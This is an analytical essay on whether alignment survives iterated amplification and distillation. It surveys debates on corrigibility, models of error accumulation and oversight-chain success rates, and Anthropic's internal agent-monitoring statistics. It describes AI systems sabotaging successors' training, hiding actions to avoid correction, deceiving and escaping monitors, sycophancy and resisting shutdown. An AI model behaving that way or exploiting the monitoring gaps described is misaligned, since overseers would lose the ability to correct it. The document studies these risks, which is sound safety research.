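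Christiano replied that detection is another task, so the performance guarantee already covers it. The task is roughly to find an input on which the new model would turn against its overseer, if there is one. He said that this literal request won't work, and that finding one that does is an important research goal. But a team that is good at the task on average will find such inputs with reasonable probability. If the team fails 10% of the time, 10% of the tests fail, which is very different from the new model failing catastrophically on 10% of inputs. Repeated testing would therefore turn an average-case guarantee into a worst-case one.

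Dai's counterexample is a team that succeeds at this task for every possible new model except the one it has actually trained. The team's average performance is excellent, but the next model still violates the control guarantee. The example is less contrived than it sounds, because the new model learned from the team's answers and grades, so its faults are more likely than most to be ones the team overlooks.

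Christiano answered that he wasn't averaging over possible models. About half of the team's work would be checking the current model repeatedly as it changes during training. A team that is bad at checking this model would be bad at half of its work, so its average performance wouldn't be good.

To make this precise, he relied on online learning, a branch of learning theory that makes no assumptions about where the questions come from. It measures a learner's regret, the total amount by which it falls short of the best model in some comparison class. If regret grows more slowly than the number of questions, then for any long enough sequence of questions S and any model M in the class,

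average score of A on S > average score of M on S − ε,

where ε is as small as one likes. Christiano's argument then goes roughly as follows:

1. The developer designs amplification so that the team can check the current model as long as A can answer certain easier questions.
2. Some learnable model M would answer those questions well.
3. By the regret bound, A eventually answers them nearly as well as M, on average.
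4. The team therefore checks the current model well on average, even though the model keeps changing.
5. If the team consistently finds nothing wrong, the model is probably safe at most stages of training.

Dai asked what "most" means here. If training has more than 100 stages and 99% of them are fine, a dangerous model may still appear at one of the remaining stages. Christiano proposed freezing a model once it seems fine and testing it for much longer. He added that any model will probably misbehave occasionally because of randomness in how it runs, so a developer would need to combine several copies anyway.

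The regret bound also limits how much a developer can conclude from a run of tests without mistakes. Suppose the bound allows A to make 20√T more mistakes than M over T questions, and that M makes none. After a million questions, A is allowed 20,000 mistakes. If it has made 19,000, it could get the next 1,000 questions wrong and still satisfy the bound. Dai made this point with a similar example, and Christiano accepted it. To guarantee a good result, the developer would have to run 1,001 tests instead of 1,000, which Christiano thought would still be a tiny part of the training.

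After release, the unused allowance could do more harm. If users' requests change, A could start making the mistakes it never made in training, and human feedback may be far too slow to correct a fast AI. Christiano agreed that this could happen, as it could with any machine-learning system. He hoped to reduce the human's part to answering very simple questions, which A could learn to do well whatever the overall task, or to remove the human. He put the chance of doing either at over 50%, assuming that iterated amplification works at all.

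Nobody has proved the second step of the argument, that some learnable model could do the checking. Dai asked what would happen if training moved on to models that no learnable model could check. Christiano planned to argue that the checking is not much harder than the impressive things an AI can already do, and that developers would test in advance whether it can handle the extra difficulty. He said this was the direction of his thinking and didn't expect the final argument to be very formal. If M can't detect a fault either, the team could miss it forever without violating the bound, so the argument doesn't rule out hidden errors unless somebody can show that a learnable model could detect them.

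Even if M exists, A still has to learn its method. A gets scores only for the searches it tries, and a search that finds nothing looks the same whether the model is safe or its fault is well hidden. Christiano hoped that demonstrations by the team would make this easier, but a team can't demonstrate a search it doesn't know how to carry out. He expected developers to be able to see in practice whether the learning was working, and he worried more about how to define the checking task. He thought the whole project would fail anyway if there were no way to train a model that can be certified as safe.

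### Corrigibility as the property to pass on

*Paul’s research agenda FAQ* (2018), a summary that Christiano endorsed as a reasonable account of his views, discusses a chain of well-meaning assistants. H asks one assistant to make sure things are going as planned, that assistant asks another, and so on. After a hundred assistants, the last one probably has an extremely distorted idea of what H cares about. The FAQ therefore concludes that IDA should pass on something closer to alignment combined with extreme caution, including caution about whether the model is aligned and cautious enough, rather than alignment alone. It explains corrigibility in these terms. When a corrigible assistant is unsure what H would approve of, it asks. If the assistant it asks is also unsure, the question goes up the chain, to H if necessary.

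Christiano argues in *Corrigibility* that an agent generally prefers to build other agents that share its own preferences, so an agent with a distorted version of H's preferences would pass the distortion on, and its successors might add more. A corrigible agent would instead want its successor to share H's preferences. It can know that H would like the next model to understand those preferences better without knowing exactly what they are.

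The assistant that cancels the small payment to the client's brother has a mistaken idea of a good budget. If it wanted its successor to share that idea, the successor would cancel the payment too. If it is corrigible, it wants the successor to follow the client's idea instead, so it helps H compare the two and leaves room for correction. H may then discover the mistake in a later round, even though nobody noticed it in this one.

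Christiano describes corrigibility as having a "broad basin of attraction", meaning that a developer only has to get close enough to the target for the models to start correcting themselves. He compares the usual picture of alignment to walking along a balance beam, where a small slip leads to a fall, and his own to walking along the bottom of a ravine, where the slopes lead back to the path. He had earlier argued for passing on a model's good intentions from round to round, but writes that he should have argued for passing on corrigibility.

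The argument depends on why the model is corrigible. A model might share H's long-term values and accept correction only because doing so currently serves them. If its values then differ slightly from H's, correction becomes an obstacle, and the model and H are adversaries. Christiano therefore wants a model that responds to H's short-term preferences, which include the preference to stay informed and in control.

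He also thinks this is easy to learn. A model needs only a rough understanding of people to predict that they don't want it to lie to them or ignore the off button. Judging whether a proposed action would mislead someone also seems easier to him than inventing a clever deception, so a model able to deceive H should be able to predict that H would object. *Paul's research agenda FAQ* sums this up by saying that corrigibility has a simple core. It compares a corrigible assistant to a person who cares deeply about the truth, knows they have blind spots, and so looks for their own mistakes and gets better at finding them. A model that is cautious enough about whether it is really helping would likewise try to become more cautious.

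Christiano calls the ravine a simplification. Some small changes to a mind would certainly send it off the path, so developers have to choose a design in which such changes are unlikely. Learned corrigibility also doesn't protect against failures on unfamiliar inputs, because the corrigibility itself may fail there. According to *Paul's research agenda FAQ*, he admits that corrigibility may turn out not to be safely learnable, or not to repair itself, which would make him far more pessimistic about his whole agenda.

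### Learning corrigibility in small pieces

Dai's *Can corrigibility be learned safely?* (2018) questions whether the claim that corrigibility is easy to learn is compatible with how IDA protects a team from attacks. He thinks corrigibility, like translation, is a skill the team loses if each copy sees only a small piece of the task. To help someone while leaving them in control, Dai builds a picture of the person, uses it to interpret the request, and weighs the request against the person's values. He can't explain most of this as a series of small steps. A team that learned corrigibility in pieces would take requests too literally and wouldn't notice when one was ambiguous.

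The team could instead learn what being helpful means from outside sources, such as texts or people, but this has the same problem. If the team shows an outside expert large pieces of a task, a manipulative piece may corrupt the expert, and the team then learns from the corrupted answers. If it shows the expert only small pieces, it doesn't get the knowledge it needs.

Christiano replied by narrowing what counts as a failure of corrigibility. Dai had imagined an AI that is asked to make money and secretly hacks into a bank because it doesn't realise that the user would consider this wrong. Christiano called this a mistake of competence. The AI would be incorrigible if it hid the hacking because it knew the user would otherwise correct it, or if it weakened the usual ways of keeping the user informed. Those failures require the AI to actively work against the user, which he thinks makes them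 much easier to avoid.

He then described his goal in three steps: reliably avoid incorrigible behaviour, find out whether and in what sense this creates a basin of attraction, and make the models competent enough to be inside it. He thought Dai's worry applied mostly to the last step. A literal-minded team could have no bad intentions and still understand people too poorly for its mistakes to be corrected. Another commenter suggested that tightly restricting a team's questions might leave it corrigible but incompetent, while allowing freer questions might make it competent but incorrigible. The commenter wasn't sure that any compromise would give enough of both.

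In the discussion, Christiano also suggested a way to keep copies from optimising for a fixed description of the user's values. H would ask a copy what to do given that the description is the best current guess. The copy then has a reason to check with the user, since the guess may be wrong. Even when asking for the fastest way to make toast, H should also ask for the drawbacks. Otherwise the copy might propose a plan that requires first stopping a human from interfering. H would have to phrase subquestions this way at every level. Christiano thought this looked doable but wasn't sure.

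### Whether deference survives greater intelligence

Yudkowsky agrees that corrigibility probably has a core simpler than the whole of human values. He doubts that training on human judgements would find it, because deferring to someone else is an unnatural way for a capable mind to think. He compares a corrigible system to an extremely intelligent one that believes 51 is prime. Such a system could exist, and its design might be fairly simple. But 51 is 3 × 17, so almost everything else the system learned about arithmetic would conflict with that belief. Training it on examples of what people would say if 51 were prime would be very unlikely to produce a belief that survived as the system became smarter.

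He thinks deference has the same problem. A person of ordinary intelligence might be raised to defer to aliens who eat babies. If that person became vastly more intelligent and began to rewrite their own mind, their own ways of thinking would probably lead them to stop deferring, however much they respected the aliens.

He thinks the induction doesn't help because its starting point is too hard to reach. A person of average intelligence couldn't build an aligned genius in a thousand years, so the first model that could reliably build a corrigible successor would already have to be very clever and therefore dangerous. He also expects training to produce a model that mostly does what the trainer wanted but goes wrong on some ordinary-looking inputs. Such a model might pass on something other than what its overseer wanted.

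Christiano replied that each model gets its own training on the strange inputs that the current system actually produces, so the plan doesn't rely on deference learned at one level of intelligence surviving at the next. He is concerned with how much larger a model must be to behave corrigibly on every input as well as do its job, and whether a team of corrigible copies can avoid introducing incorrigible aims. In his view, the model only has to avoid irreversible harm, not match human judgement exactly, so it can keep a wide margin and refuse anything that comes close.

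In this reply, *Paul's research agenda FAQ* says that most of the assurance comes from training every new model directly, with rewards for approved behaviour and questions about its thinking, rather than from what the model inherits. Previous models still help to set the rewards and check the answers, so they have to be good judges. The reply therefore leaves in place Dai's requirement that the ability to detect bad models survive each round.

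Yudkowsky also suspects that the recursion adds nothing. If people knew how to check individual steps of thought so that the whole came out intelligent and corrigible, he argues, they could build such an AI directly. Christiano agreed that anyone with a safe form of amplification could probably also build a safe AI without it, though that AI would need a huge amount of computation. He took this as a good reason to expect amplification to be hard. He compared the situation to AlphaGo Zero, which used a method that would play perfect Go with unlimited computation but needed repeated training to play well in practice. He put the chance that alignment methods will scale up without constant new work at more than one in three, and understood Yudkowsky to put it below one in ten.

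Neither side's argument settles what a nearly corrigible model would do. One commenter expected a broad basin of models that seem corrigible only until they are powerful enough to turn on their overseers. The commenter thought IDA might still be fine if the team could reliably detect incorrigible thinking, but not if it could inspect only the model's explanations. In a milder case, a sycophantic model that agrees with everything H says can look like one that accepts correction, but it does not aim for H to learn the truth. When Africa and Mani trained flawed models on their own answers, sycophancy usually got worse, so a model that is nearly corrigible in this way may not move back towards corrigibility.

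The researcher Max Harms agrees with Christiano that corrigibility has a basin of attraction, but he doesn't expect it to emerge by itself from training a model to satisfy people's immediate preferences. He proposes making corrigibility the model's only goal. Such a model would have no reason to resist being switched off, as it might if it also had a goal like curing cancer and hadn't finished. If it fell slightly short of being corrigible, it may still help its developers to fix the problem. Harms said in an interview with Robert Wiblin that essentially nobody had tested this idea, with no training runs and no benchmarks, so the claim that corrigibility repairs itself still rests mostly on argument.

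### The argument about current models

In November 2025, Hubinger, who now works at Anthropic, argued that alignment was still hard and unsolved. Adrià Garriga-Alonso, an AI safety researcher, disagreed and applied the induction to the models that companies were building. He argued that if model N is aligned, it can help people align model N+1. For most of its training, N+1 is less capable than N, so N can help establish good values early, and training can preserve them from then on. He cited Claude 3 Opus, an Anthropic model from 2024, as evidence that the induction has an aligned model to start from.

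Garriga-Alonso cited a 2022 experiment by Samuel Bowman and colleagues as evidence about the step from one model to the next. People who answered difficult questions with help from an unreliable chatbot did better than either the people or the chatbot did alone. He took this to show that people with AI help can supervise a stronger, misaligned model, and that most of the evidence favoured IDA.

Others thought the experiment showed less than that, because the people and the chatbot were good at different things. In one task, people had five minutes to answer questions about a story of about 5,000 words, which would normally take 15 to 30 minutes to read. The chatbot had the whole text, but the people understood what they read better. One commenter who had worked on a follow-up study found a case in which the chatbot quoted a passage to support its answer, and the person noticed that the passage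 supported a different answer. People will have less to contribute once models are better at nearly everything. In IDA, the overseer is supposed to be stronger because it uses more computation, and the experiment didn't test that.

Hubinger called Garriga-Alonso's plan the main hope and gave it a reasonable chance. He considered current models quite well aligned, but worried that the gap between each model and the next would grow, making every step of the induction harder. He cited a finding by the research organisation METR that the length of tasks AI systems can complete grows exponentially. A commenter objected that this depends on the units. The logarithm of an exponential is a straight line, and progress was also roughly linear on an index of benchmark scores that the commenter had helped to develop. Hubinger replied that the difficulty of overseeing a smarter system is what matters,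 and that people can't always split this task into easier parts.

The induction also applies to bad properties. Companies will probably use their models to design the next ones, and Hubinger mainly fears that a misaligned model will sabotage that work so that its successor shares its aims instead of the developer's. The model wouldn't need to be capable of taking over the world itself, because it could leave that to a more capable successor. He added that Anthropic still relied extensively on people to catch alignment problems, so the models weren't yet aligning one another on their own.

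He also thought it plausible that developers will be able to tell that a model is misaligned but have no good way to fix it, since training against the warning signal may only teach the model to avoid setting it off. Garriga-Alonso thought developers could do a good deal of such training without ill effects, as long as the model was already close to aligned. He listed claims that would count against his view if they proved false, including that each new model's values stay close to its predecessor's and don't drift arbitrarily far over many generations.

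## How errors add up over many rounds

A fault that hardly matters in one round of IDA can become serious after a hundred, depending on whether later rounds can repair it. Two simple models describe the extremes. In the first, a single failure ruins every later round. In the second, each amplification removes some of the accumulated errors. Both use invented numbers for illustration, because nobody has measured the real values for IDA.

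### When one failure is final

Suppose each round has a 99.9% chance of success, and a failure in any round is permanent. A model could cause such a failure by sabotaging its successor's training. The chance that t rounds in a row succeed is 0.999ᵗ, which is about 90% for 100 rounds and 37% for 1,000. It drops below one half at round 693.

A commenter on Armstrong's discussion with Christiano saw a dilemma in how many steps to take. An overseer can more easily judge a successor that is only slightly more capable, which gives a developer reason to take many small steps, but each extra step is another chance to fail.

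The result changes a lot if the failure rate varies between rounds. Christiano hopes that corrigible models will help to make their successors more corrigible. If the failure rate started at 0.1% and halved every round, the rates of all rounds would add up to 0.2%, and the loop would have a 99.8% chance of never failing. Hubinger instead fears that the gap between each model and the next will widen and make every step harder. If the failure rate started at 0.1% and grew by 5% per round, the chance of getting through 100 rounds would be about 7%, compared with 90% at a constant rate.

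### Chains of weaker overseers

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, tried to estimate how often one step of oversight succeeds. They had language models play four games in which a "Guard" tries to catch or resist a "Houdini":

- In Mafia, five villagers try to work out which player is secretly eliminating them.
- In Debate, a judge decides which of two debaters is right.
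- In Backdoor Code, one model hides a malicious function in a program, and another inspects the program.
- In Wargames, an AI at a fictional company tries to escape, and a monitor tries to stop it.

The researchers gave each model one Elo rating as a Guard and another as a Houdini, and compared both with a rating of its general ability. They then calculated the chance of success for a chain in which a trusted model oversees a somewhat stronger one, which then oversees a still stronger one. The chain works only if every step does, so its chance of success is the product of the chances for each step.

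In the simplest version of their theory, a model gains one point as a Guard and one as a Houdini for each point of general ability. Let G be the gap in general ability between the first overseer and the final model, and let A be the Guard's advantage over a Houdini of equal general ability. With n equal steps, each step succeeds with probability

1 / (1 + 10^((G/n − A)/400)).

The table applies this formula to an invented case with G = 800 and A = 600.

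| Steps | Gap at each step | Chance that one step succeeds | Chance that the whole chain succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 800 | 24% | 24% |
| 2 | 400 | 76% | 58% |
| 4 | 200 | 91% | 68% |
| 10 | 80 | 95% | 61% |
| 20 | 40 | 96% | 46% |
| 100 | 8 | 97% | 4% |

So the best compromise in this case is four steps. Smaller steps help at first, but a Guard with this advantage still fails about 3% of the time against a Houdini of equal ability, and that risk accumulates over a long chain. If the Guard has no advantage, every step is more likely to fail than to succeed, and Engels and colleagues prove that a single step is then best.

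Using the ratings from their games, they estimate that with a gap of 400 points in general ability, the best chain would succeed 51.7% of the time in Debate, 13.5% in Mafia, 10.0% in Backdoor Code and 9.4% in Wargames. The Debate figure is less impressive than it looks, because a judge who guesses is right half the time.

These estimates are probably too pessimistic for IDA. The Guard is a single model and usually the weaker party, whereas H works with many copies and should be stronger than the model under inspection. But under the Elo formula, an overseer succeeds 99.9% of the time only if its rating is about 1,200 points above its opponent's. Search gave AlphaGo Zero a lead of 2,130 points over its network alone, so gains of this size are possible in Go, but that result doesn't measure how much consulting copies improves a person's ability to detect deception.

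The calculation also treats the steps as independent. Engels and colleagues point out that real steps may depend on one another, so errors could compound or fade. For example, if an overseer misses a fault in one step, the faulty model becomes the overseer in the next. The Houdinis were also ordinary models instructed to deceive, and a model that learned to deceive in training might behave differently.

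Even a low failure rate may be too high if developers repeat the process often. Engels and colleagues therefore propose measuring a half-life, the time until the chance of having kept control drops to 50%. With a 0.1% chance of permanent failure per round, the half-life is about 58 years if rounds are monthly, but less than two years if they are daily. This matters for IDA because Christiano expects iteration to happen continuously during training, which leaves no natural unit for counting rounds.

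### When later rounds can repair the damage

Many alignment errors aren't final. If an assistant cancels the payment to the client's brother, H can restore the payment and train the next model to leave it alone. Let m(t) be the percentage of the model's acts that involve an alignment error after round t. Each amplification removes a share c of these errors, and each distillation adds δ percentage points of new ones:

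m(t+1) = (1 − c)m(t) + δ.

The errors stop growing when amplification removes as many as distillation adds (cm = δ), so m settles at δ/c. The table uses δ = 0.5 points and starts with a model that has no errors.

| | c = 0.5 | c = 0.1 | c = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| After 1 round | 0.5 points | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| After 10 rounds | 1.0 | 3.3 | 5 |
| After 100 rounds | 1.0 | 5.0 | 50 |
| In the long run | 1 | 5 | No limit |

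With c = 0, the errors would increase until they affected everything the model does. With any fixed c above zero, they level off, so the loop can lose some alignment in every round and still be stable, much as Mennen argued. But the models never become free of errors, because each new one still has the 0.5 points that its own distillation added.

Hidden errors change this result. Suppose 0.45 of the 0.5 points are errors the team can detect and 0.05 are hidden. Each round, the team removes half of the detectable errors and none of the hidden ones.

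| Rounds | Detectable errors | Hidden errors | Share of all errors that the next amplification removes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.45 points | 0.05 points | 45% |
| 10 | 0.90 | 0.50 | 32% |
| 50 | 0.90 | 2.50 | 13% |
| 100 | 0.90 | 5.00 | 8% |

Detectable errors settle at 0.9 points, while hidden errors reach 5 points after 100 rounds and continue to grow. Hidden errors are a tenth of the errors that distillation adds, but after 100 rounds they make up most of those that remain. A developer who tracks only the errors the team finds would see a flat line from about the fifth round.

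The last column falls even though the team hasn't become worse at its job. The team repairs the errors it can find, so a growing share of the remaining errors are ones it can't find. A high repair rate in the first few rounds is therefore weak evidence about the rate in the hundredth.

The team may also get worse at removing errors, because copies of the model do most of the checking and errors that build up in the model can spoil the checks. Suppose the share of detectable errors that the team removes falls steadily from 50%, when the model makes no errors, to zero, when errors affect 10% of its acts. While there are hardly any hidden errors, detectable errors settle at 1 point. By round 60, the level at which they would settle has risen to only 1.7 points, which might not alarm anyone. From round 80, when hidden errors pass 4 points, no stable level exists and detectable errors keep growing.

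In this example, the loop also becomes less able to recover from an accident, such as a bad batch of training data. At the start, it could recover as long as detectable errors stayed below 9 points. By round 60, it could recover only if they stayed below 5.3 points.

The value of c might also rise, because later teams are more capable and may have better transparency tools, which could reveal errors hidden from earlier teams. If each team could find just 1% of the hidden errors, their total would level off at 5 points instead of growing forever. If a new tool in round 100 let teams remove half of the hidden errors each round, the total would drop from 5 points to about 0.1 within ten rounds. This would work only if the tool arrived before the errors did permanent harm and the model had not learned to evade it.

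### What repetition does on its own

The experiment by Roe and colleagues, who found that dispositions mostly persist or fade when models train on earlier models' outputs, has no overseer. It therefore shows what repeated copying does when nobody tries to correct anything. The researchers first gave a model one of seven traits:

- a mystical, gushing tone, which they call "bliss"
- superstitious optimism, or "lucky"
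- sycophancy
- hopelessness
- contempt for human nature
- a negative view of shares in the chip company Nvidia
- broad misalignment, such as giving harmful advice

They then had the model write text, trained the next model on that text, and repeated the process. Another AI model scored the strength of the trait from 1 to 100. The researchers counted a run as amplifying the trait if a model from the fourth round or later scored at least 15 points higher than the first model with the trait.

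In one setting, the models answered people's questions about work, health and other personal matters, and in each round the researchers trained a fresh copy of the original model on the previous model's answers. Traits rarely grew over the rounds, and whether they did depended on small details. The lucky trait grew when the researchers used 24 examples to create it, but with 26 examples it had almost vanished by the sixth round. When they repeated the 24-example run ten times with different random seeds, the trait never grew. Sycophancy grew in five of ten such repeats. When the researchers also retrained the first model, neither trait grew in any repeat.

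In the second setting, the models wrote free-form documents instead of answers. The trait grew in 12 of 270 runs. In both settings, models with a growing trait usually became less coherent. One model with the "lucky" trait ended up writing almost nothing but lucky emojis, which an overseer would have noticed.

These results suggest that an error won't usually grow just because models copy one another. But "mostly idempotent", the phrase in the paper's title, means that further copying changes little, so it doesn't reliably remove the error either. With enough training data, the bliss trait persisted for at least 20 rounds. Every round started again from the original model, so the text carried the trait from one round to the next. When traits did fade, it was because the copying was imperfect. Imperfect copying could also weaken a trait that developers want to keep, such as corrigibility,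 though the researchers didn't test a desirable trait.

The third setting used direct preference optimisation, which trains a model to make preferred answers more likely and rejected answers less likely. In each round, the preferred answers came from the latest model and the rejected ones from the original. When every round continued training the latest model, traits reliably grew stronger over a wide range of settings, sometimes to an extreme. The models generally remained coherent, although their sentences became much shorter. When every round started from the original model, the growth mostly disappeared, and in the one exception it stopped after the second round.

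This difference matters for how developers run IDA. IDA's pseudocode doesn't specify whether distillation starts with a fresh model, but in the 2018 experiments the same network kept learning throughout. If developers keep training the same network and also distill by reward, their setup is closer to the one in which traits grew. Starting each round from an early model would reduce this risk, but developers would have to repeat much of the training.

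Roe and colleagues used small datasets and only 12 test questions per trait. They tracked only the trait they had planted, so their results are little evidence about δ, the new errors that each distillation adds. In the preference experiments, the latest model's answer always won, without anyone judging the answers. In IDA, the team would choose the winner and could choose against the trait if it noticed the trait.

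### Self-training with an outside correction

Other researchers have added a source of correction to this kind of loop. Gillman, Freeman and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Correcting Self-Consuming Loops for Generative Model Training*, studied models that train on a mixture of real data and their own corrected outputs. They prove that after t rounds, the distance between the model's parameters and the best possible ones is at most

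τ(1 + r + r² + … + rᵗ) + rᵗd₀, with r = ρ/(1 + γ).

Here d₀ is the starting distance, τ is the new error that each round adds because of limited data and imperfect training, ρ is the share of old error that survives a round without correction, and γ is the strength of the correction. The formula has the same form as the repair model above, with τ in place of δ and r in place of 1 − c. The bound settles at τ/(1 − r), apart from a very slow increase in τ. If ρ is 0.9, this limit is 10τ without correction and about 1.8τ with γ = 1.

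The theorem assumes an ideal corrector, which moves the model's outputs towards those of the best possible model. With γ = 1, it mixes the two in equal parts. A developer who had such a corrector would already have what IDA is meant to produce. The theorem also assumes that the model starts close to the best one and doesn't train on too much of its own output.

Gillman and colleagues ran a practical test with a model that turns descriptions such as "crawl across the floor" into the movements of a human figure. The model trained for 50 rounds on real movements and its own, with only 64 of each in one experiment. Without correction, its movements followed the descriptions less and less, and a figure's leg sometimes went through the ground. The model avoided this collapse when a physics simulator replaced each generated movement with the closest physically possible one before training.

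The simulator worked because the laws of physics don't depend on the model. But it can correct only movements that break those laws. If the figure waved its left hand when the description specified the right, the movement would still be possible, so the simulator wouldn't correct it. H can similarly check whether a guest replied by opening the mailbox, but can't look up whether an assistant has given enough weight to a client's family.

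In *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification*, Yi, Liu and colleagues (2025) study correction by a verifier that can be wrong. In their theory, a model estimates some unknown quantities from data, produces new data, and retrains on whatever the verifier accepts. They show that the model moves towards the verifier's estimates of those quantities rather than their true values. A stricter verifier speeds this up but doesn't change where the model ends up.

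Such a loop can improve at first and then get worse. Suppose the true value is 0, the verifier's estimate is 1, the model starts at −3, and each round halves the model's distance from the verifier's estimate. The model moves to −1, 0, 0.5 and 0.75, and continues toward 1. Its error falls from 3 to 0 in two rounds, then rises toward 1. A developer who stopped measuring after the second round would miss this rise and think the loop had succeeded.

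Yi and colleagues tested this on a model that draws handwritten digits. It started with 500 real images, and in each round a second network, the verifier, selected the 10% of the model's drawings that looked most real. After 40 rounds, the best version scored 21.17 on a measure of image quality where lower is better, compared with 17.56 for a model trained on all 60,000 real images. With weaker verifiers, improvement stopped early or reversed, and without a verifier the images became much worse.

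These results suggest that an error can stay hidden in IDA in two ways. If H's team wrongly approves of something, such as softening bad news, the loop pulls every model towards that mistake, but the error grows only as far as the team's view allows. If the team can't see some aspect of behaviour, nothing pulls the model in either direction, so new errors can accumulate from round to round, like the hidden errors in the repair model. The theory assumes that the verifier's view stays fixed, but in IDA the verifier includes copies of the changing model.

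Yasunaga, Shamis and colleagues (2024), in *ALMA*, ran a longer loop with a language model. It resembles IDA in that each model learns from the best of many attempts:

1. People wrote scores for 4,000 answers, and the researchers trained a copy of the model on these scores to act as a judge.
2. Several versions of the model together wrote 200 answers to each of 50,000 new questions.
3. The judge picked the best answer to each question.
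4. The researchers trained the original model on all the answers selected so far, then returned to the second step.

The model kept improving over ten rounds, while earlier methods typically stalled after about three. Its final average score was 8.22, close to the 8.25 of Meta's own version of the model, which was trained on millions of human annotations. Yasunaga and colleagues credit the continued improvement partly to restarting from the original model in each round. Restarting also mostly stopped traits from growing in the preference experiments of Roe and colleagues.

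So a small amount of human judgement can guide a loop for at least ten rounds, according to general tests of helpfulness, though these don't measure hidden errors. The judge also trained on 20,000 of its own scores, so any mistaken preference in the original 4,000 could have persisted throughout.

### Whether human judgement keeps pace

In the formal description of IDA, H is the same human in every round. But a real person changes, partly from using the model. If an assistant softens bad news in its reports, a client who reads them every day may begin to find blunt reports rude. H's standards could shift in the same way. H would then stop correcting the fault, and c would fall to zero for that fault without anyone noticing.

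*Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences* (Wei, Xie and colleagues, 2026) describes this process mathematically. In each round, a model offers several outputs, a person tends to choose those closest to their current preferences, and the next model trains on the chosen outputs. The person's preferences then move some of the way towards the new model's average output. If they move 10% of the way each round and the model's average output stays the same, about 35% of the original difference is left after ten rounds.

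When all the training data come from this loop, an output with a large enough initial advantage eventually displaces all the others, and the person comes to prefer it. Many different outcomes are stable, so the result depends on where the loop began. The model and the person end up agreeing completely, but a developer can't infer from their agreement whether the person would originally have approved of that result.

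Adding a fixed set of reference data in every round changes this. Wei and colleagues prove that, with enough reference data, the loop ends in the same place whatever the starting point. In IDA, the reference data could be judgements that H made before the first round, or judgements by people who have never used the model. It is unclear how much is needed. If a person picks their favourite kind of output over their least favourite about 88% of the time, a general bound in the paper guarantees a single outcome for fixed preferences only when reference data make up over 99% of the training data. This is a worst-case figure, so much less may be enough in practice. Old judgements are also little help with tasks that nobody had thought of when H made them.

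Using models from several developers wouldn't necessarily solve the problem either. *When and How Human Curation Backfires* (2026) finds that when several models repeatedly learn from one another's outputs, human curation can make them fit human preferences less well.

H's attention is limited too, and the balance between people and AI can change quickly in a company that uses its models to develop new ones. According to Anthropic figures reported in Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, its model Claude "led" 26% of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. Leading means that Claude can complete most of a task from a high-level instruction while a person supervises. Claude didn't work fully autonomously in any area that Anthropic measured.

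About 30,000 AI agents were working at any one time on Anthropic's most-used internal platform. An automatic monitor checks all their actions before they take effect. In August it blocked over 21,000 of more than a billion decisions, or about one in 47,000. A second automatic system examines records of the agents' work afterwards and flags around 100,000 a week for further automatic review. About 50 of these reach a person. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that the second system flags one or two records in every thousand, which implies that people see roughly one in every one to two million.

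These figures need some caution. Anthropic calls the index a prototype and bases it on internal records such as Slack messages. There is no standard way to measure how much of a project an AI leads, and Anthropic acknowledges the risk of using AI to evaluate AI-generated work. The records that reach people are the ones that seem most important, so people may learn more from 50 of them than from thousands chosen at random. Staff who supervise Claude's projects also see some of its work in other ways. Anthropic isn't running IDA, although it faces the same question of whether people can still correct each model before it helps build the next.

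The figures do suggest that c will depend less and less on what people notice themselves and more on what automatic checks flag for them. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* announces plans to give independent evaluators access to the company's internal systems and data, which would add people from outside. But the numbers of blocked actions and escalated records don't measure how many faults the checks miss. To estimate c, a developer could plant known faults in each new model and measure what share the overseers find and remove. A fall in that share from one model to the next would be an early warning, although the test would cover only faults that someone thought to plant.
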